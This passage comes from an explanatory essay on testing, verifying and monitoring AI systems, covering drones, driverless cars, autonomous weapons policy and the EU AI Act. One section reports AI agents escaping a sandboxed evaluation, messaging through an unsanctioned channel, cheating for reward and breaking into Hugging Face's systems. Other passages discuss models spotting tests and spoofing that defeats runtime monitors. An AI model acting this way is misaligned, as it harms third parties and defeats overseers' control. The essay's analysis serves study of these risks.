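The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose the drone fails once in 10,000 landings on dry ground but once in 20 on snow. If the company tests it in summer, it has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 landings without a failure. In a winter when half the landings are on snow,

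failure rate = 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5 per cent

which is 25 times the limit that the test seemed to establish. The trials also have to be independent. If the weather decides whether landings fail, 100 landings on each of 30 days may be worth little more than 30 trials, and 3/30 is 10 per cent.

Changing the software undermines the record too, because the old trials tested a different product. Developers can often argue that a small change leaves most of the evidence intact, but Amazon's two drones crashed after a software update. The problem is worse for armies. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, point out that armies buy platforms on a timescale of decades, while the AI models on board may need to change within days or hours. That leaves no time to repeat a six-month test campaign after each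 change. Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, which would ideally recheck only what a change affects, but they don't expect a demonstration before 2027.

An enemy can change a system's failure rate. Suppose one paint pattern in 10,000 hides a lorry from a classifier. In random testing, the classifier would fail 0.01 per cent of the time. But an enemy who discovers the pattern will paint it on every lorry, and the failure rate in battle could approach 100 per cent. Sofia and colleagues therefore treat methods that have worked in cars and factories as unproven for defence until somebody has tried them under adversarial conditions.

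### How many miles would prove a car safe

The best-known use of this arithmetic is from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would need

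3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent better than people would take around 11 billion miles, or 500 years, because so small a difference only becomes visible after many deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

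Waymo's cars have since covered more than 270 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the company's comparison with human drivers includes crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is therefore much stronger than the evidence about deaths alone. Much of the evidence also came from cars that were already carrying passengers.

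### Simulation and the search for failures

A simulator can run a million landings overnight, which brings 3/n down to 3 in a million, but that limit applies only to the simulated drone. If the programmers left out wet leaves on the landing pad, a million clean runs are no evidence about wet leaves. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, for instance, assumed perfect sensors. Engineers can check a simulator by flying the same manoeuvres in reality and comparing the results, but only for conditions they can stage. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) acknowledges that safety, security, cost and logistics limit its live tests, and wants rigorous validation of the simulations that supplement them.

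Random trials are also a slow way to find rare faults. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, engineers need about three million runs. A deliberate search is faster. Engineers score each run by how close it came to failure, such as the smallest gap between a drone and a wall, then vary the conditions of the worst runs and try again. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues did this with ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They used reinforcement learning, which often exploits loopholes. That is a problem when it trains a controller, but it helps in finding faults. They rewarded it for finding likely sequences of events that ended in a near miss.

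The results of such a search need correcting before they give a failure rate, because the search visits dangerous conditions far more often than real life does. Suppose a drone fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated flights in fog at dusk, and such conditions occur on one real flight in 1,000. Their contribution to the real failure rate is

0.02 × 0.001 = 1 in 50,000 flights

If the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, and the failures may simply be somewhere it didn't look.

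### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input in a given range, instead of testing samples. For example, a toy network might compute max(0, x − 2) + 1, where x lies between 0 and 5. Then x − 2 lies between −2 and 3, max(0, x − 2) lies between 0 and 3, and the output lies between 1 and 4. This proves that no x in the range can produce an output of 5, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many values to try.

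The standard example for real networks is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones. It uses another aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed to advise either "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Nobody could then read the advice off a table, and a network might give absurd advice in situations between its training points.

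In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks against ten properties. Each network has 300 units that output either zero or their input, like the max in the toy example. For any one pattern of zero and non-zero units, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are 2^300 patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Reluplex program made the problem manageable by ruling out large groups of patterns at once and splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

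The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, within set ranges of distance and speed. It found violations in some other checks. For example, when the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, a network should either repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict", but the program found an input for which one network did neither. The program ran out of time on another check.

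The proof about the aircraft ahead is narrower than it sounds. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft would meet in

1,800 / 1,940 ≈ 0.9 seconds

or less, if they were at the same height. A turn would hardly help by then. The proof shows that the network isn't absurd in this situation. It doesn't show that the drone would escape, which would require a proof about a whole series of advisories, the drone's response to each and the other pilot's behaviour. It also takes the measured distance and heading as correct.

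A subtler problem is that computers round numbers, so a mathematical proof of safety may not hold when the system runs. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this rounding to construct images that fooled classifiers a verification program had certified as safe.

Neural networks that process camera images are much harder to verify. They can have millions of units instead of 300, though that obstacle may shrink as verification programs improve. The more fundamental problem is specifying what to prove. A few inequalities about distance and angle can express "another aircraft is directly ahead", but nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a tank.

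### How a runtime monitor works

If engineers can't prove that a complicated controller is safe, they can put simpler safeguards around it. Lui Sha described the usual arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that does the job well, a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly, a safety boundary the machine must not cross, and a rule for switching between the controllers.

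On a drone, the complex controller might be a neural network that plans the flight, and the simple one might only brake and hover. Several times a second, the network outputs a command. Before the motors carry it out, the monitor calculates where the drone will be at the next check and whether the simple controller could still stop it inside the boundary from there. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over until the drone is well inside the boundary again, so that the two controllers don't swap back and forth at the edge.

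With this design, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the switch, not the network. Those three parts may amount to a few hundred lines of code. The network can change every week without invalidating that work, as long as the drone's weight, brakes and sensors stay the same.

A similar system already protects pilots of the US Air Force's F-16s. Its software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and makes it climb. Here the "complex controller" is the pilot, who may have fainted in a tight turn. The system is credited with saving more than ten pilots.

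### A worked geofence

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a drone must not cross, such as the edge of an airport. The monitor has to switch well before the fence, for the same reason that a robot needs to start braking before a person reaches it:

switching distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) + position error

Suppose the drone flies straight at the fence at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, including the wait for the next check, and the position could be wrong by 5 metres. Then

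switching distance = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) + 5 = 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres

If the monitor waited until the drone reached the fence, the drone could travel up to 60 metres past it, plus any error in its position. If a tailwind raises its ground speed to 25 metres per second, the drone needs about 96 metres, even if the wind doesn't weaken its braking. At 10 metres per second, it needs only 22.5 metres. A fixed warning line would be too close to the fence on some flights and farther away than necessary on others, so the monitor should recalculate the warning distance from the current speed.

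The margin can interrupt normal flights. In a permitted strip 120 metres wide, a drone crossing at 20 metres per second is always within 65 metres of one side, and would have to brake almost as soon as it turned towards a fence. The operator can make it fly more slowly or accept a smaller working area. Shrinking the margin instead would take away the room the drone needs to stop before the fence.

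### Where monitors fail

A monitor needs a safe fallback to switch to. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs down, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. At 25 metres per second in a 30-degree bank, its turning circle has a radius of about 110 metres, and the whole circle has to fit inside the fence. A car on a motorway may have no safe option for several seconds, because stopping in the lane and swerving can both kill someone. After a collision in San Francisco, a Cruise car switched to a fallback that would have been sensible after most collisions, but it dragged a woman along the road.

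False sensor readings can defeat the monitor as well as the rest of the system. If an attacker's false satellite signals make the drone appear to be 300 metres inside the fence, the monitor will let it fly out. A second source of position, such as onboard motion sensors, would reveal a sudden jump in the satellite position. But motion sensors drift, so the monitor must tolerate small disagreements, and an attacker can exploit that by shifting the false position by half a metre per second. After five minutes, the drone is 150 metres from where its software places it.

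Harms are hardest to deal with when nobody has set a limit that rules them out. The power-line drone that skips the far side of each pylon never leaves its permitted area, so a limit on where it flies does not catch the failure. A fence around the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have kept the Russian drone on its target, but the drone should not have been sent there. Monitors are good at enforcing limits on position, speed, force and temperature because instruments measure these directly. A rule such as "do not strike near civilians" needs a detector for civilians, which would be another neural network that misses some of them.

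An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to it. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing that response into an update strategy before deployment. They also recommend that owners keep revising a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use. If the system violates a safety claim while in use, that counts as evidence against the argument, and the developers have to fix the system or revise the claim.

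ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon strikes, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. Software could easily enforce this delay. The delay would help a person who can see the target and spot an obvious mistake. It would have made no difference in Minab, because the reviewers there had far more than five seconds but were given the wrong records.

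### American rules for testing autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires much of this. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Developers must test the weapon again after changing its software. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though some supervised defensive weapons are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency.

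The directive governs weapons, so it largely does not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve, such as Maven. CSIS argues for extending it to software that selects targets and directs weapons without further intervention by an operator.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order to update the directive, also requires an annual review. It calls for standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress provides the money, a test range for AI. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That standard is ambitious, given that Hodge and colleagues regard safety guarantees as void outside those conditions. The deadline for the update passed in early September, and no new version of the directive appears to be public.

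In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive. This is misleading, because the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it expressly covers weapons that need no further human action once activated. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want weapons that work.

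The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill in Congress that would write the review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could be the most valuable provision, because near misses are far more common than accidents and outsiders currently see almost none of them. ARI would go further and require proof of robustness before the Pentagon awards a contract. This would catch problems while they are cheap to fix, but the proof would soon be out of date for software that changes every week.

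The draft bill gives DOT&E the job of checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. He justified the cut in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The office was back up to 45 posts by that September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, with some leaving the list for ordinary reasons such as finished tests or cancellation, but the number of programmes per post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8.

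The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the effects of the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for too many programmes, or for programmes outside their expertise, and that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies. GAO found a higher risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it found no confirmed case of this happening.

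Hegseth's defence is that the Pentagon should "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He has a point, because people can also die because a weapon arrives two years late. But faults that testers miss add to operational risk, since they emerge in use, where they can harm soldiers and civilians.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

Strict testing is also the main alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for it in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She expects AI in weapons to fail in the ways it has failed in cars: detecting objects that aren't there, handling uncertainty poorly, making bad plans, and having latent faults that surface only in unusual circumstances. She considers generative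 AI highly unsuitable for weapons because its output varies unpredictably and it can't reliably check itself.

Cummings's main lesson is that latent faults appear in the real world. Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks is a good example. It appeared after many millions of miles and continued after the company's first fix. Cummings therefore warns that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights, and she wants governments to pay for physical test ranges and agree on common test procedures. She prefers this to outright bans because the same technology has many civilian uses.

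The obvious objection is that no range can reproduce open combat. Suppose a drone may meet 10 kinds of terrain, 10 kinds of weather, 20 types of vehicle, 10 forms of deception and 10 arrangements of bystanders. That makes 200,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of them would take

200,000 × 3,000 = 600 million trials

Testers don't need to test every combination of conditions separately, because a drone that copes with rain over fields and rain over forest will probably cope with rain over scrub. But an enemy will look for a combination where that inference fails. Self-driving cars are easier to test because hardly anyone tries to make them crash, and companies can release them gradually, under supervision, among the people they will later drive past. An army can't test an armed drone this way in an inhabited village, because it might attack the residents.

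Testing can still justify allowing a weapon for narrower uses. A military could test a weapon against incoming missiles at sea, allow it only for that use, and have a monitor disable it elsewhere. This would in effect ban every use the tests didn't cover. Cummings's argument about civilian technology is a good reason not to outlaw image recognition, but it is weaker against a rule on use, such as the proposals in the Geneva talks to restrict where these weapons may operate. Such a rule would still need independent testers with enough staff to say when the evidence is insufficient.

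## How the harms differ from those of general-purpose AI

A narrow system usually does harm by doing its one task badly, or by doing it well for someone with a bad aim. A general-purpose system can cause harm in both ways too, but it can also do things that nobody gave it as a task. Typical systems of the two kinds differ on these points:

| | Narrow system | General-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
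| Possible actions | A few that its makers chose, such as an alert, a turn or a strike | Anything it can do with text, code and the tools it has access to |
| Time until an error becomes physical | Often seconds, if it moves something | Usually longer, because a person or another machine has to act on the output |
| Specifying and testing the task | Often possible within the operating conditions | Possible only for a sample of its uses |
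| Planning and deception | Within its task, if at all | Across many tasks, and in plain language |
| Spread of a shared fault | To every machine with the same software | To every product that uses the model, in many industries |
| Who can stop it | Whoever has the switch, given enough time and a working link | The company that runs it, or nobody once others have copies |

### The Hugging Face break-in

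In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its language models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, with each copy running commands on a computer to pursue a task. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments without internet access. Many got around the isolation and exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not meant them to use. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

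According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this. The company found four patterns behind it: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking over goals from other agents. Before the break-in, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was

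(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other. Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had got by cheating. They carried on because the test's published description included a check on how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's own version had no such check, so the extra days of hacking didn't raise their scores at all.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation, which METR published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An online explainer, *The Hugging Face Incident*, counts 1,206 agents with some involvement, about 700 of which took part in the attack. In at least 20 cases, the agent's written reasoning included the question of whether to join the attack or other cheating. METR found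 no evidence that any agent tried to warn a person.

*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had cheated. This explains much of the episode, which OpenAI itself compares to the racing boat that circled for points. But cheating at an assigned task doesn't fully describe the behaviour in OpenAI's full account, published a month after Woodward spoke, in which agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group.

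OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, so the episode is good evidence of what such models can do when poorly contained, but weaker evidence about those products.

### Why a gun detector could not do this

A gun detector has two possible outputs for each video frame: alert or no alert. An agent's output is text, and even a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take

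10,000^100 = 10^400

different forms. Most are nonsense, but some are working commands for whatever computer the agent can reach. The detector cannot run a command or read the reply, and it normally stops learning before anyone installs it. A hacker could take over the computer it runs on and launch an attack from there, but the hacker would do the planning.

The boat is a closer comparison because it also learned to exploit its score. It could only steer and use similar controls inside a game, so the worst result was that it went in circles. The agents had a similar flaw in their training, but because they could type commands, it led to a break-in at another company.

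Narrow systems can plan, and some can deceive. A chess program looks many moves ahead, a poker program bluffs, and the simulated claw that moved in front of the camera fooled the people rating it. But none of them can apply a trick from one task to another, so the poker program can't write a misleading email.

### Speed, testing and control

Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg less than six seconds after its radar first detected her. The events at OpenAI lasted more than two months, and nobody was physically hurt. An agent left the first message on May 12, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19.

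Slow failures give people more time to respond, but that helps only if the right people find out. A team at OpenAI saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. The analyst who noticed the changes at the school in Minab did so years in advance, but that warning also didn't reach the people who needed it.

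Testing is harder for general-purpose systems partly because they have so many uses. A drone must land 3,000 times without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 landings. If customers use a language model for 10,000 kinds of task, testing each kind to the same standard would take 30 million trials, and customers would find new uses during the testing.

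A general-purpose model may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The agents at OpenAI reasoned in writing about how they would be graded. A drone's landing software can also do better in a test than in use, but usually because the conditions differed, as when software tested in summer is used in winter. Engineers can fix that by testing in winter too, but a model that can recognise tests may still behave differently when they change the test conditions.

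Shared faults have an extra twist with agents. In San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars got stuck because they all followed the same cautious rule, but no car learned anything from another that day. Agents that can exchange messages can pass on what they find. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment. Then

probability that at least one finds it = 1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70 per cent

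If they work alone, about one agent gets out on average. If they share messages, all 1,200 may follow the first.

People's ability to stop a system depends more on where it runs than on how general it is. OpenAI could halt the test and lock away the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because everything was on computers it controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia used narrow AI, and nobody could recall it after launch either.

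### Two views of the danger

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the world should build narrow AI systems instead of general ones. He argues that the gravest danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. In his view, governments should prevent this combination, and developers should build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, can be highly autonomous and skilled, but it lacks generality because it can only drive.

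This argument is sound about the worst case. Engineers can put a fence at the furthest point a robot arm can reach, but nobody can set a similar limit on a model that writes and runs code. In practice, though, companies would lose a lot without general models, which do jobs for which nobody has built a tool and are often the quickest way to build one.

Other critics think attention to future general systems has distracted from present harm. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that debate about whether AI might help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon has crowded out discussion of the surveillance and targeting systems that armies already use. Some of those systems contain general models, so they aren't defending generality. But their argument fits the record of narrow systems. Limiting what a system could do didn't protect Herzberg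 or the three people in Zaporizhzhia, because one system could still drive into someone and the other could still explode.

The larger risks of general systems are still mostly forecasts. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control but could not yet do so, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was. Five months later, a small part of the forecast came true when agents at OpenAI left a test environment and attacked a third party together, though OpenAI was still able to shut them down. Some harm from chatbots has also already happened, including the self-harm cases that Mengesha and colleagues found.

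Comparing a steady harm with an unlikely disaster requires a probability:

expected deaths per year = probability of the disaster per year × deaths if it happens

Suppose one type of narrow system kills 100 people a year, and a general system might cause a disaster that kills a million. The general system's expected toll is higher, at 1,000 deaths a year, if the yearly probability of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, and lower, at 10, if it is 1 in 100,000. Past experience can't show which probability is closer to the truth. With 95 per cent confidence, four years without a disaster rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53 per cent, and the models have changed a great deal over those years.

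So people who agree about every recorded accident can still disagree about which kind of AI is more dangerous. They can also support restricting both. The Future of Life Institute, for example, also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, many of which use narrow AI.

### Language models that control robots

Language models can now operate robots, so general-purpose systems can act on the physical world as narrow ones can. Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind announced in March 2025, builds on the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 model and turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements.

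Suppose a humanoid that runs such a model packs car parts in a factory and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If it handles a part every 30 seconds, it will fail

120 × 0.05 = 6 times an hour

which might be tolerable if it only drops a part. A success rate doesn't show whether the failures were dropped parts or an arm swinging into the space where someone works.

A robot controlled by a language model has the weaknesses of both narrow and general-purpose systems. Like a narrow robot, it can misjudge a distance, fail in unfamiliar light and break someone's arm within a second. Its language model can also produce an open-ended set of plans, which nobody can test in full. The robot may even follow instructions that it was only supposed to read, such as the words on a wall sign, which an ordinary detector would treat as a shape. The agents at OpenAI showed a related weakness when they adopted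 goals from each other's messages.

Large models can also be slow. The robot arm in the earlier calculation needed to start braking when a person was 1.1 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If a language model took 2 seconds to react, the distance would grow to

1.1 + (1.6 + 1) × 1.9 ≈ 6 metres

A laser scanner or a runtime monitor should therefore be responsible for stopping the robot. A designer can also restrict the model to five movements that engineers have already checked. The robot then has a narrow range of actions even though a general model chooses among them, so much of the earlier material on testing applies again.

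### General-purpose models in military work

In 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude, a family of language models from the American company Anthropic, in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that its uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Claude was also reportedly part of the Maven Smart System by the start of the war on Iran.

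In such a combination, image recognition may still miss a tank in the snow, and the database may still be out of date. The language model adds a different weakness because it can present uncertain evidence as fact. If the recognition software gives an object a score of 0.6 for "launcher" and a summary calls it "the launcher", the officer who reads the summary won't see that the identification was uncertain. A model that summarised the old record for the Minab school would have described a naval base. Public accounts of the strike don't establish whether Claude handled that target.

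A general model can also help people build weapons that use narrow AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) describes people using Claude this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one Russian case, developers used Anthropic's coding tool to write and test software for a swarm of small attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The drones were to select targets and detonate with no human in the loop, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*.

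Anthropic concludes that general skills in coding and data analysis carry over to work that used to need weapons engineers. The cases only partly support this. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and the published accounts give no sign that the Russian swarm ever flew. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see what people type into its own models but not what they do with other companies' models or in a workshop.

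If the swarm had worked, its software would have been narrow, with the familiar problems with surrendering soldiers and petrol stations, plus any coding mistakes made by the general model. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, which it could do because it controls the computers Claude runs on. But The Insider notes that the developers had saved the results in their own files. Cutting off their access to Claude would not switch off a drone built from those files.

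### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, asked the company to loosen its restrictions and allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on reliability. His judgement of the technology fits the evidence on testing, since nobody has shown how to measure a language model's error rate in choosing targets on a battlefield.

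In the government's reply, Todd Blanche, who heads the Justice Department, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon and "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that might withdraw its software during a war. But an Anthropic official testified that the company had no remote access to the Pentagon's copy of Claude, no kill switch and no way to update it without the Pentagon's knowledge, according to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If that is right, Anthropic could not stop an operation, although it could refuse to sign a contract.

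In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon cancelled the company's contracts and began to remove Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. A district judge ruled for the company in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

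At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If Claude is too unpredictable for the Pentagon to trust, it is also too unpredictable to pick targets by itself. The court did not have to decide that point, because the case was about Hegseth's powers over suppliers.

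### Two tracks in European law

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for risky uses of AI. *AI Act Redline* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act applies both to companies that supply AI systems and to those that supply general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the developer, whatever customers do with the model. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train belongs in this group.

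The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on the use, so they apply to both narrow and general systems. They cover a list of uses that includes face recognition, some police work, and safety components in electricity and water supply. A camera system that only detects guns doesn't obviously fit any entry on the list, although a false detection by one brought armed police to Kenwood High School. The rules also cover AI in products that already need outside safety checks, except for machines, which the Machinery Regulation now covers separately.

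The high-risk duties, which cover matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, don't apply yet. Listed uses were due to comply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The technical standards and the national authorities that have to enforce the rules were both late. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), less than a week before the original deadline.

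If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private electricity company could therefore install a new copy of an old control system in 2029. This exemption spares suppliers from redesigning products that work, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements.

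The Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous it is. It therefore doesn't cover an attack drone that chooses its own targets, though it lists software that screens job applicants as high-risk. European governments kept control of defence, so national rules and the laws of war still govern their armies' weapons. The exemption depends on how the AI is used, so the Act would apply to an army's face-recognition software if a police force adopted it.
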